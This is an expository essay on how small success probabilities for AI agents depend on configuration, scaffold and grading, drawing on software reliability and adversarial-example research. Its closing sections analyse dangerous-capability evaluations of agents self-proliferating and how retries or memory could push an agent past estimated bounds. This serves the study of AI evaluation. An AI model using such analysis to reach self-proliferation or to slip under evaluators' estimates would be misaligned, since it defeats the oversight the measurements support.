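# Which sampling distribution a small AI task success probability is defined over

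## What a success probability is a probability of

An AI agent's success probability on a task is the chance that it completes the task in one attempt. An agent here is a language model plus a scaffold, the software that prompts the model repeatedly and lets it use tools such as a web browser or a command line. Companies measure success probabilities to find out how reliable their products are. Safety researchers measure them for harmful tasks, where even a tiny chance can matter because a model with a billion users makes many attempts. With the right statistical methods, they can estimate a one-in-a-million chance from far fewer than a million runs.

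Any such estimate applies to one setup. "The model completes this task once in a million runs" describes the model with a certain prompt, scaffold and compute budget. However precise that estimate is, it does not imply that "the model cannot do this task", because the second claim covers every setup that someone might plausibly try. People easily confuse the two claims, partly because they use the same phrase, "the probability that the model succeeds", for several different numbers.

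### A run as a chain of random draws

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a sampler draws one token according to those probabilities, and the next step starts from the lengthened text. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) therefore write the probability of a whole output as the product of each token's probability given all the tokens before it. An agent's run is a longer version of this process. The scaffold executes the commands the model writes and adds the results to the text, and the model continues until it submits an answer or exhausts its budget. A grader then marks the run as a success or a failure.

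The sampler on a computer is only pseudo-random. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, points out that the same seed, inputs and arithmetic produce the same run every time, so one can read a success probability as the share of seeds that lead to success. That share has no value until someone has settled everything else:

- the model's weights, meaning the numbers it learned in training
- the prompt, with any hints in it
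- the scaffold, including how much of the earlier conversation it keeps
- the tools
- the sampling settings, chiefly the temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more or less likely
- the budget of tokens or time after which the run stops
- the starting state of the files, machines or game that the agent acts on
- the grading rule

The first six items make up the configuration, and the last two are part of the task definition. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, make nearly the same division. They define a success probability only for a fixed agent configuration and a fixed grader, and they include any randomness in the environment, such as a simulated user's replies, in the distribution over runs.

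### Three quantities

Write c for a configuration and keep the task the same throughout. The fixed-configuration probability is

p(c) = the probability that a run under c succeeds.

Repeated runs under c estimate this number. They randomise the outcome and leave p(c) itself where it was.

In actual use the configuration varies too, because people write different prompts and reach the model through different products. If Q(c) is the share of runs that use configuration c, the average probability is

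p̄(Q) = Σ Q(c) p(c), summed over every c in use.

Milletarì and Kundu do the same calculation for a mixture of tasks. If an agent succeeds with probability 0.2 on a task that comes up 75% of the time and with probability 0.8 on a task that comes up the other 25%, its average success probability is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35, which is not its success probability on either task. They also warn that more attempts cannot correct for an unrepresentative mix of tasks, and the same applies to an unrepresentative mix of users.

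Claims about what a model can do need a third number. Evaluators use the word elicitation for the effort they spend on prompts, scaffolds, budgets or training to get the best performance a model can give. Let the elicitation set E be the stated set of configurations that a capability claim covers. The best-configuration probability is

p∗(E) = sup { p(c) : c in E }.

Here "sup", the supremum, is the smallest number that no p(c) in the set exceeds. It equals the maximum if some configuration attains it. Each p(c) with c in E is at most p∗(E), and so is the average p̄(Q) if every user's configuration is in E. A single configuration in E with a high p(c) therefore shows that p∗(E) is at least that high, but putting an upper limit on p∗(E) requires an argument that covers every configuration in E.

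Which number to use depends on the decision. *State of What Art?* (2024) defines average and maximum performance over a set of differently worded instructions. It recommends the maximum to a developer who will build one wording into a product, and the average to makers of a new model who want to know how well it handles paraphrased instructions.

All three can be far apart for a single model. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small games whose rules the player has to discover, and ARC Prize, the organisation that runs it, tests models on two scaffolds, or harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the model's visible notes and replies. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and summarises long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for one OpenAI model at six levels of reasoning effort:

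| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The scores measure how few actions the model needs compared with people, so they are not probabilities, but the same three calculations apply. Each cell gives the score for one fixed configuration. The equal-weighted average of all twelve is 71.5%, and the best is 99.9%. An evaluator who tried six effort levels with only the Standard harness would have put the best at 62.7%, and the search would have looked reasonably thorough.

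### Estimating a small probability

The obvious way to estimate p(c) is to run the agent n times and count the successes. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) note in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* that the first success takes 1/p runs on average. For a one-in-a-million task with ten-minute runs, that is about nineteen years of machine time.

A string of failures puts an upper bound on the success probability p. If the runs are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The 95% upper bound is therefore about 3% after a hundred failures and one in a million after three million. Estimating p to within 20% of its value, with 95% confidence, takes more runs than bounding it, because the evaluator needs to see roughly a hundred successes. If p is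 one in a million, that means about a hundred million runs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) calls plain sampling computationally infeasible for probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹.

Rare-event methods avoid this problem. The two main families, importance sampling and splitting, date from the 1950s, according to *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015).

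Importance sampling draws runs from an altered distribution, the proposal distribution, in which success is common, and then corrects for the change. If a run y has probability f(y) under the original configuration and g(y) under the proposal, a success counts as f(y)/g(y) instead of 1. With s(y) equal to 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the expected value of the estimate is Σ g(y) s(y) f(y)/g(y). The g cancels, leaving Σ s(y) f(y), which is p(c) for the original configuration even if the proposal succeeds half the time. The one condition, as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) states, is that the proposal gives some probability to every successful run that the original could produce.

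Splitting samples from the original distribution but changes which runs get to continue. The evaluator starts many runs, scores how far each one got, drops the worst, and replaces them with copies of better runs that continue from the point of progress with fresh random draws. Multiplying the fractions that survive each stage gives the estimate. If one run in ten passes each of six stages, the estimate is one in a million, and a few hundred runs can measure each one-in-ten fraction quite well. Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2015), in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*, proved that, with the right implementation, the estimate is correct on average for the original process whatever progress score the evaluator picks. A poorly chosen score makes the estimate noisier but does not change which probability the method estimates.

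### One task under two configurations

Suppose the task is to find a certain flaw in a program. Configuration A is a model with a bare prompt and no tools, and its success probability is p(A) = 0.000001. Configuration B has the same weights, plus a debugger and a longer budget, and p(B) = 0.3. The evaluators, who know only about A, use a rare-event method and report a probability between 0.8 and 1.2 in a million, which is an excellent estimate of p(A).

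If the evaluators improve their estimate of p(A) to within 2%, then to within 0.2%, the interval narrows around one in a million, but p(B) stays as unknown as before because all their data come from runs under A. A second model that behaves identically under A but has p(B) = 0 would have produced the same data with the same probability, so no analysis of those data can tell the two models apart. To learn about B, the evaluators have to run B or assume something that links the two configurations, such as a limit on how far B's distribution over runs can lie from A's.

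The average is nearly as sensitive to rare configurations as the maximum. If one user in a hundred runs configuration B and the others run A, the average success probability is about 0.003, three thousand times p(A). If only one user in 300,000 runs B, the average is still about twice p(A).

Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, produced an even wider gap in a controlled experiment. In each episode, a model saw a fact early and later had to pick it out from ten options. With a scaffold that kept the full history, a small Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 5.5, succeeded in all 200 episodes. With a scaffold that dropped the oldest turns, it succeeded in none of the same 200. By the 3/n rule, those failures put its success probability below 1.5%, but that bound applies only to the scaffold that dropped turns. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna fell from 200 successes to 15. The remaining difference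 between the two models came mostly from grading, because Luna usually guessed while Haiku chose no option, which the grader scored as zero.

Lencevicius designed these episodes so that the model could not look up the lost fact again. In a version where it could, both models scored 200 out of 200 even with the forgetful scaffold, so the size of the swing is a poor guide to ordinary tasks. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a case closer to practice. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the benchmark's public games with the official harness and 38.3% once OpenAI retained the model's earlier reasoning and summarised old turns instead of deleting them. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's own results for GPT-6 Astra show an effect in the same direction.

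### Why "any configuration whatever" is too wide

If E contained every configuration, p∗(E) would be 1 or close to it for almost any task a computer can do, and the number would no longer describe the model.

A prompt can contain the answer, so that the system only has to read the input and repeat it. Sunehag treats this as the extreme case of a general tradeoff between information and work. Partial hints also help a lot. In a search for one particular string of twenty binary digits, a blind guess succeeds about once in a million tries (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). Each digit given in the prompt halves the number of candidates left, and all twenty bits, less than three characters of ordinary text, make success certain.

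The prompt may also supply a method. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Ask, and it shall be given* that a single finite Transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, can compute any computable function if it gets the right prompt. The prompt encodes a program, and the network executes it step by step. They constructed this network by hand and assumed exact arithmetic, so the theorem does not show that a commercial model would do the same. It does show that the highest success probability over all prompts may reveal little about a model. For their network, that maximum is 1 on every computable task because the prompt's writer can supply the program.

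Scaffolds raise the same difficulty. The benchmark's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), came with a "harness" that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying recorded human play, so the quality of the model hardly matters. Other cases are harder to judge. On a variant of one game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had built around a few of the other games. On another game it scored 0.0% both ways. The 97.1% could reflect an ability that the bare interface had hidden, or the researchers' own understanding of such games, written into software. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that the interface does not stop models from solving such games, but that specially engineered harnesses are a poor measure of general intelligence.

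Sunehag's remedy is to fix the boundary of the system before making any comparison. Everything the scaffold writes into the prompt counts as outside help if the system is the model alone, but as the system's own work if the system is the whole workflow, in which case only hints from outside the workflow count as help. Sunehag then caps the length of the outside input and the amount of work, and takes the highest success probability over the inputs that remain. The caps allow a useful instruction but, if they are tight enough, exclude a finished solution.

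Saying that a model cannot do a task also requires a probability threshold. The usual sampling rule gives every possible output a probability above zero, as *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) observes, so in principle any answer would appear eventually. That paper counts a question as within a model's capability only if the chance of solving it in one attempt exceeds a threshold, typically between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. The threshold would have to be much lower for a dangerous task that many people might attempt.

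A usable claim of inability therefore has the form p∗(E) ≤ t, with both the set E and the threshold t written out. Choosing and testing E requires separate methods, but the wording of a claim can by itself determine whether it is true. When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, its official leaderboard allowed one system prompt, no tools and no special harness, and the best frontier model scored 0.50%. By September, ARC Prize was reporting results for both the Standard and the Provider Adapter harness, labelled separately. The claim "GPT-6 Astra scores at most 62.7%" is true for the settings ARC Prize tried with the Standard harness, but false if E also includes the Provider Adapter harness, with which the model scored 37 points higher.

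## Software failure rates and image classifiers as earlier cases

Engineers who certify safety software faced this problem decades before language-model agents existed, and researchers who tested image classifiers faced it again in the 2010s. Both groups estimated a small probability of failure over one distribution, and people wanted to use the estimate for another. The mathematics is the same for a small probability of success.

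### Failure on demand

Some safety software acts only when another system has a problem. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, give the example of a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system. Each time the shutdown system is needed counts as a demand, and the suitable measure of such a system is its probability of failure on demand.

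A program usually does the same thing whenever it gets the same input, so the randomness in its failure probability comes from the inputs. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, therefore treat inputs as random draws. They call the list of inputs, with how often each occurs, the program's operational profile. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, set out a systematic procedure for constructing one.

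Suppose demands fall into classes. Let πᵢ be the share of demands in class i, and θᵢ the chance that the software fails on a demand from that class. Then

probability of failure on demand = Σ πᵢ θᵢ.

This is the same average probability p̄(Q), with classes of demand in place of configurations. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) uses the same quantities to allocate testing effort.

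Musa and Ackerman brought in statistics because nobody can test every input. Even a modest program has far too many, and an input that works can differ by a single bit from one that fails. So testers draw test cases in the proportions given by the profile, record how long the software runs between failures, and stop when the estimated failure rate is low enough.

Testers may also depart from the profile on purpose. Repeating common inputs soon stops revealing anything new, so testers can cut the repetition and find failures faster than users would. In Musa and Ackerman's example, testers find failures twice as fast, so the failure rate measured in testing is halved to predict the rate in service. This method resembles importance sampling but is cruder, and it depends on knowing how the test distribution relates to the real one.

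### When the profile changes

A shutdown system might receive 99% of its demands during routine operation and 1% while the plant is restarting. If it fails on one routine demand in 100,000 and one restart demand in 100, its probability of failure on demand is 0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 0.00011. If the operators begin to restart the plant more often, so that restarts account for 20% of demands, the probability rises about eighteenfold, to about 0.002, even though the software hasn't changed.

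In practice the engineers do not know the θᵢ. Suppose they have run 30,000 tests in the old proportions without a failure. By the 3/n rule, the probability of failure is at most about one in 10,000, with 95% confidence. But only 300 of those tests were restarts, so the failure probability for restarts could be as high as 1%. Under the new profile the bound becomes 0.2 × 1%, or one in 500, twenty times the old bound. In general the old bound grows by a factor equal to the largest ratio of new share to old share in any class. If a class never came up in testing, the ratio is infinite and the tests put no limit on its failure probability. Bishop and Povyakalo (2017) treat this problem of mismatched test and operating profiles in full in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*.

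The correction works because only the weights change. The program stays the same, so each θᵢ does too. If an evaluator replaces an agent's scaffold, the θᵢ may change.

Even for ordinary software, this correction is often impossible because it needs classes within which the failure probability stays constant. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that people speak loosely of a product's reliability when they mean its reliability in a particular environment, and that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. In 1993 they knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. Mechanical engineers can test a part under more stress than it will meet in service and expect it to survive the milder conditions. This reasoning seldom works for software, because its failures come from particular combinations of events and no one knows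 how to rank environments by how hard they are on a program.

Wohlin argued in *Re-Certification of Software Reliability without Re-Testing* (1995) that a change in usage will probably make the old reliability figure too optimistic. Testing according to a usage profile removes faults from the parts people were expected to use most, and when habits change, people start using parts that were barely tested. In his invented example, testers find and fix seven of an estimated fifteen faults, and the software meets its target of 50 time units between failures. Wohlin then simulated a new profile with the eight remaining faults. The first failure came after 10.25 time units and the second came 1 time unit later. The gap between failures did not exceed 50 until the seventh failure.

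More testing under the old profile does not solve these problems, although for a long time the amount of testing required was the more obvious obstacle. Some aircraft systems had to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini assumed that the tests resembled real use and calculated how much confidence a failure-free record would justify. An observer with no prior knowledge who has seen t₀ hours without a failure should give the software a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of surviving another t hours, which means even odds of surviving another t₀ hours. To expect a median of a billion hours before failure, the observer would first have to see a billion hours without one, or about 114,000 years.

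By 2011 cheap computing had eased that constraint. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observed that engineers could simulate very extensive testing, and that other doubts then mattered more, such as whether the test equipment recognised every failure. They also objected to readers who attributed to them a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ on what anyone could demonstrate, and wrote that the limit depends on the system and the evidence available about it.

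The field settled on stating the profile with the claim. Musa and Ackerman's model statement gives the probability of 1,000 processor-hours without failure "in a probabilistically defined environment", and they have the supplier and customer agree on the profile before an acceptance test. *A Formalism for Conservative Claims about Dependability* lists two assumptions next to its failure probability: that the testers detect every failure, and that they select each test case with the probability it has in operation.

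Companies still want to reuse a product's good record in a new setting. Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, discuss products with a service history that a buyer wants to install in a different environment. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers an autonomous vehicle that has driven safely in one area and moves to a related one. It gives the old record partial weight, adds any evidence from the new area, and treats the belief that the new area is no worse as an explicit, uncertain input. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) calls for operational profiles for language models too.

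### The share of perturbations that fail

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a label, such as "panda", to a picture. In the 2010s researchers found that very small, carefully chosen changes to a picture could make a classifier mislabel it. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples. Much later research either searched for such examples or tried to prove that none existed within a given distance of a picture.

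Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, estimated a different quantity, the share of perturbations that cause an error. That requires a distribution over perturbations, which they call the input model. A simple input model gives equal probability to every perturbation that changes no pixel by more than a set amount.

They estimated the share by splitting, scoring each perturbation by how close the network was to preferring a wrong label. A classifier has no later random steps to redraw, so they moved each copied perturbation by a random walk that could not fall below the score already reached.

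Their first test used a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Other researchers had already determined by formal proof whether each of 500 properties held for this network. Violating inputs existed for 172 of the properties and not for the other 328. Splitting classified all 500 correctly. Plain sampling, with ten billion draws for each property, missed eight of the rarest violations and took about three minutes per run, while splitting typically took three seconds. The largest network they tried had about two million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

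The choice of input model mattered here much as the operational profile does for software. Webb and colleagues tracked a handwritten-digit classifier as it was trained to resist perturbations of up to 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. It became more robust to perturbations of up to 0.2, but after about twenty rounds of training it started to become less robust to perturbations of up to 0.3.

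### How a rare failure can be close by

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, here scaled from 0 to 1. Suppose we add independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each number. Suppose also that the boundary between a classifier's right and wrong answers is flat and lies at a Euclidean distance of 0.5 from the original picture.

The noise causes an error only if its component straight toward the boundary is large enough to cross it. That component has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the boundary is five standard deviations away, so the probability of an error is about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷.

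Someone who knows the direction takes a step of length 0.5. A typical noise perturbation has length 0.1 × √150,528, or about 38.8, so the directed step is 78 times shorter. Nearly all of the noise's length lies in the other 150,527 directions, where it has no effect. If the directed step is spread evenly over the picture, it changes each number by 0.0013.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give the general relation for a flat boundary. If noise of standard deviation σ causes an error with probability μ, the nearest error lies at distance

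d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For the picture above, with σ = 0.1, the formula gives:

| Error rate under noise | Distance to nearest error | Typical noise length ÷ that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 | 167 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 | 82 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.60 | 65 |
| 1 in 10¹⁵ | 0.79 | 49 |

Cutting the random error rate by a factor of ten million, from one in a hundred to one in a billion, increases the distance to the nearest error from 0.23 to 0.60.

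Real boundaries are not flat, but a theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that, for a given error rate below one half, a flat boundary keeps errors as far as possible from a typical noisy picture. A known error rate under noise therefore guarantees that at least half of the noisy pictures have an error within the distance d, whatever the boundary's shape. Random sampling can never prove that no errors lie nearby, however, because an error region shaped like a thin needle could come within 0.01 of the original picture and still have a probability under random noise far below one in a billion, or even exactly zero.

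### What Ford and colleagues measured

Ford and colleagues tested how well the flat picture describes actual networks. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the classifier erred 1% of the time. They then looked for the nearest error with a gradient-based search, which follows the slope of the network's output towards a wrong answer. On the standard image datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most images fell close to the line that the formula predicts. They concluded that adversarial examples are about as near as the classifiers' error rates in noise would lead one to expect.

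The formula was less accurate for single images. With noise of 0.08, one classifier mislabeled a panda as a miniature poodle in 0.1% of trials. From that rate, the formula predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. When the search was widened to any wrong label, it found an error at 0.024, so the poodle prediction, though good for that error, was a poor guide to the nearest error of any kind.

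One classifier of handwritten digits, trained on adversarial examples, resisted small worst-case changes well but did worse than an ordinary classifier under random noise. Its accuracy with Gaussian noise was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary classifier, and with "pepper" noise it was 27.5%, compared with 81.4%. Ford and colleagues attributed this to a decision boundary that was far from flat.

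Even "accuracy under noise" can depend on details that are easy to leave unstated, such as how the images are saved. An ImageNet classifier labelled 57% of pictures correctly under severe Gaussian noise when the researchers added the noise in memory, but only 10% on the published version of the same test, whose makers had saved the noisy pictures as compressed JPEG files. People can hardly see the difference between the two sets of pictures.

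### Chance or an opponent

For failures that arise by accident, the random measure is better. Webb and colleagues use the example of a network that recognises objects in the path of a self-driving car. Such a network will almost certainly misclassify something, so the manufacturer learns very little from a proof that a counterexample exists. It needs to know how often errors happen and whether that rate is below the risk it can accept, which searching for counterexamples does not show. Yang and colleagues make the same point about language models: finding an input that triggers a failure does not show how often the failure occurs.

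Webb and colleagues also write that, against an effective adversary, the distance to the closest counterexample may matter more than how common counterexamples are, which is what their measure estimates. Their algorithm reports zero once its running estimate drops below a chosen floor, about 10⁻¹⁰⁹ in one experiment, and an adversary's counterexample can lie in a region less probable than that.

The worst case is much harder to measure. Computing it exactly is intractable for large networks, so researchers search for errors instead, and a poor search can miss errors that exist. Several published defences against adversarial examples had looked successful for this reason. They disrupted the gradients that the search follows but did not remove the errors. Ford and colleagues tested these defences with random noise and found no improvement over an undefended classifier. They recommended the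 noise test as a routine check on any claim to have removed the nearby errors. This seems right, although passing the test would not establish the claim.

How well the three-in-ten-million figure predicts an opponent's success depends on what the opponent can do. An opponent who can only submit pictures with random noise will need about 3.5 million attempts on average, but one who has the network's weights can compute the direction of the boundary and succeed with a single picture.

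## Forty failed runs from prepared starting points

In 2024 Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published tests of whether language-model agents could "self-proliferate", for example by setting up their own infrastructure or acquiring resources. One task, "Implement paper", had four milestones. For each milestone, the evaluators prepared a state in which the earlier ones were already complete and ran the agent from there ten times without help. Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all forty runs.

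Phuong and colleagues used this record to derive an upper bound of less than one in 2,700 on the probability that one complete trial succeeds. Two years later, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, used the same forty failures to bound the risk from a campaign of many attempts. They could bound the chance of completing the task at 1% for up to 185 attempts under one assumption about what the agent loses when an attempt fails, but for only 10 attempts under another.

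### How ten failures per milestone become one in 2,700

Ten failures are weak evidence about a single milestone. An agent that passed it 31% of the time would still have about a 2.5% chance of failing all ten runs, so the upper limit on the success rate at 97.5% confidence is 31%.

The milestone method gets a much smaller number by multiplying. It assumes that an agent can complete the task only by passing every milestone in the given order. Then

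P(success) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × P(M₃ | M₂) × P(M₄ | M₃),

where P(M₂ | M₁) is the chance of passing the second milestone from a state in which the first is complete. Each factor is larger than the product and so takes fewer runs to measure. Højmark and colleagues proved that, when the assumption holds, dividing a task this way never makes the estimate noisier for a given number of samples per milestone.

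Phuong and colleagues combined the four milestone success probabilities using Bayesian statistics. They started from a uniform prior, which treats every success probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely before the test. After ten failures at a milestone, the mean of its updated distribution is 1/12, and the product of the four means is about 1 in 20,700. The reported bound is higher because it is the 97.5th percentile of the product's distribution.

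That bound depends on the prior. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues used a rule without one. If the milestone probabilities are p₁ to p₄, the chance of forty failures is

[(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)]¹⁰.

They treat a combination of probabilities as plausible if this chance is at least 1/40. Among plausible combinations, the product p₁p₂p₃p₄ is largest when all four probabilities are 8.8%, which gives about one in 16,600. The two bounds differ because the Bayesian one describes what someone with a uniform prior should believe after the test, while the other comes from a procedure that errs at most 2.5% of the time, whatever the true probabilities are.

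By the same reasoning, forty failed complete trials would also have limited the success probability to 8.8%. Distributing the forty failures over four milestones changes that limit to 8.8% to the fourth power, which is about 1,500 times smaller. The agent failed forty times in either case, so the reduction comes entirely from assuming that the four factors multiply.

### Which runs the product describes

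The milestone method resembles splitting, but splitting estimates the right probability because each stage starts from states that the process itself reached. *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptative Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting* (2015) notes that the product formula requires samples from the conditional distribution at each stage.

An intermediate state that an evaluator writes by hand may not represent the states the agent reaches on its own. Suppose that half of the agent's successes at the first milestone leave a tidy workspace, from which it passes the second milestone 40% of the time, and the other half leave a messy one, from which it never passes. The correct factor for the second milestone is then 20%. A hand-written state might give 40%, or more if the expert's code is better than anything the agent writes. It might also give less, because the agent has no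 memory of writing that code and has to work out what it does. So the product for "Implement paper" describes runs that start from states the evaluators prepared and follow the steps and order they chose.

Højmark and colleagues tested how far such a product is from the real success rate. They chose ten tasks in which each subtask depended on the result of the one before. Most of the tasks came from GAIA, a benchmark of questions for AI assistants. The agents used a terminal, ran Python code and solved logic and mathematics problems. Most of them ran on GPT-4o, but some easier tasks used GPT-3.5-turbo. For each task, they made 100 complete runs to measure the actual success rate and 100 runs per milestone to estimate it. They generally started later milestones from the agents' own earlier successes, which removes most of the problem with hand-written states.

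They then graded the complete runs in two ways. Under idealised grading, a run succeeded only if the agent submitted the correct value for every milestone in the right order. The actual success rate fell outside the milestone method's 97.5% interval for one of the ten tasks. Even correct intervals would miss at least one task in ten about a fifth of the time, so this is a good result for the method.

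Under outcome grading, a run succeeded if its final answer was right. With this grading, the actual success rate fell outside the interval for seven of the ten tasks, and the milestone estimates were consistently too low.

In some successful runs, the same agents had skipped a milestone, taken the steps in another order or never submitted an intermediate value. The product of the milestone probabilities leaves these runs out. If an agent completes a task by the prescribed route once in 1,000 runs and by some other route once in 50, its real success rate is about 2%, but the milestone method will give 0.1% however many runs the evaluator adds. Højmark and colleagues had picked tasks that suited the method, and they expect larger errors on more realistic work, such as debugging a large codebase, where an agent can start with any of several bugs.

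Phuong and colleagues used a second method for milestones that an agent never passed. At each step the model proposes several continuations, the evaluators rank them by the probability the model assigns them, and a human expert picks the first that seems to make progress. Picking the i-th continuation multiplies the estimated success probability by 1/(i(i+1)). Even picking the top-ranked one halves the estimate, so an agent that gets through ten trivial steps without real help gets an estimate of one in 1,024. Højmark and colleagues identified this as importance sampling with the wrong weights. On their tasks, the estimates bore little relation to the actual success rates and were consistently too low.

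For a safety claim, the dangerous error is an estimate that is too low. I would therefore be wary of the one-in-2,700 figure, even for the two Gemini models on the original scaffold, without a good argument that no other route to the goal existed.

### What a failed attempt erases

The one-in-2,700 figure is for a single trial, but an agent in use can try again. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues count attempts one milestone at a time and consider what happens after a failure. Under full reset, any failure sends the agent back to the beginning. Under full retention, the agent keeps every milestone it has passed and loses only the failed attempt. Tasks with occasional checkpoints fall between the two.

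With full reset, the agent needs four successes in a row. In B attempts there are B − 3 places where such a streak could start, and each streak has a probability of at most p₁p₂p₃p₄. The chance of completing the task is therefore at most

(B − 3) × p₁p₂p₃p₄.

If the product takes its largest plausible value, one in 16,600, this stays below 1% for budgets up to 169. The bound is slightly loose because it counts streaks starting at every attempt, although the agent is sometimes already partway through the task. A computer-assisted proof covering all plausible combinations of the four probabilities raises the budget limit to 185.

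These are attempts at single milestones. The limit is 166 when counted in complete trials, which run until the agent fails or finishes. The two counts are close because an agent with such low success rates usually fails at the first milestone.

With full retention, four successes anywhere among the B attempts are enough. At 8.8% per attempt, an agent has about a 0.8% chance of at least four successes in ten attempts and about a 1.2% chance in eleven, so the 1% limit holds only up to ten attempts.

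The choice of rule greatly affects the chance of success over a longer campaign. For example, the forty failures do not rule out an agent that passes each milestone 8.8% of the time. In 185 attempts, that agent would complete the task with a probability below 1% under full reset and above 99.99% under full retention.

Running more tests helps far more under one rule than under the other. For four milestones, with every run a failure, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate these largest budgets for a 1% risk at 97.5% confidence:

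| Failed runs per milestone | Attempts, full reset (formula only) | Attempts, full retention |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 40 | 37,061 | 37 |

Doubling the runs at each milestone roughly halves the highest plausible value of each probability. Under full reset, the budget depends on the product of all four probabilities, so it grows about sixteenfold once the numbers are large, compared with about twofold under full retention.

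Anyone using the record therefore has to decide which rule fits the task. Full reset might suit an intrusion in which every mistake locks the agent out and the defenders clean the network. Full retention seems to fit a programming task better, since the files normally survive a failed step. For "Implement paper", I find the budget of ten much easier to believe than 185.

### Three conditions and the transport assumption

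Either budget applies to a deployed agent only if its campaign satisfies three conditions, which Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call domination conditions:

1. The agent moves only as the model describes. A success takes it forward by one milestone, and a failure takes it back as far as the reset rule requires. It cannot skip a milestone, find another route or keep progress that the rule erases.
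2. Every attempt uses up one unit of the budget, though the agent may stop early.
3. After every possible history, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is no higher than the probability that the evaluators' runs sample at that milestone. The history includes the agent's memory, the state of its scaffold and any random choices made so far.

The bound applies even if the agent learns, changes its strategy or takes advice from a user, as long as the conditions hold. The proof works backwards from the last attempt. With one attempt left, an agent that meets the conditions is no more likely to finish than a simple process that passes each milestone at exactly the capped rate. It follows that the same is true with two attempts left, then three, and so on up to the full budget.

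The transport assumption is that the deployed agent meets all these conditions, with the same probabilities as in the evaluators' sampling from their prepared states. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues state that the audit does not test this assumption.

Højmark and colleagues' outcome-graded tasks show how the first condition can fail. The third condition is stricter than it may look because it must hold after every history, including one in which the agent has just failed and learned why.

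In *LEAF*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much such a history can help. They gave language-model agents control of a simulated robot arm and 40 tasks with hidden traps, such as a lock that opens only when the key turns the unusual way. On most of these tasks, the scene reset to exactly the same starting position after a failure, and the agent had up to three attempts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 45% of first attempts. Total success after three attempts was 62% when a fresh copy with no memory made each retry, and 86% when the same agent continued with its history.

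Given two more attempts, agents without memory solved about 30% of the tasks they had initially failed, and agents with memory solved about 75%. An evaluator who had tested only agents without memory on those tasks would have set the cap far too low.

Leaving failed attempts in the prompt can also reduce performance. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on eight reasoning tasks and found drops of 10–20%, because the models went on to make errors with a similar structure. *LongPuzzleBench* (2026) compared retries on a screw-removal puzzle with and without memory of the earlier failure, and its results suggest that the memory had no effect on completion. None of the 24 summaries carried over from a failed attempt proposed a different plan.

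The third condition fails if even one reachable history raises the probability of success above the cap, whatever happens after the others. These results therefore do not cancel out for someone who wants an upper bound.

### A hidden cause shared by every attempt

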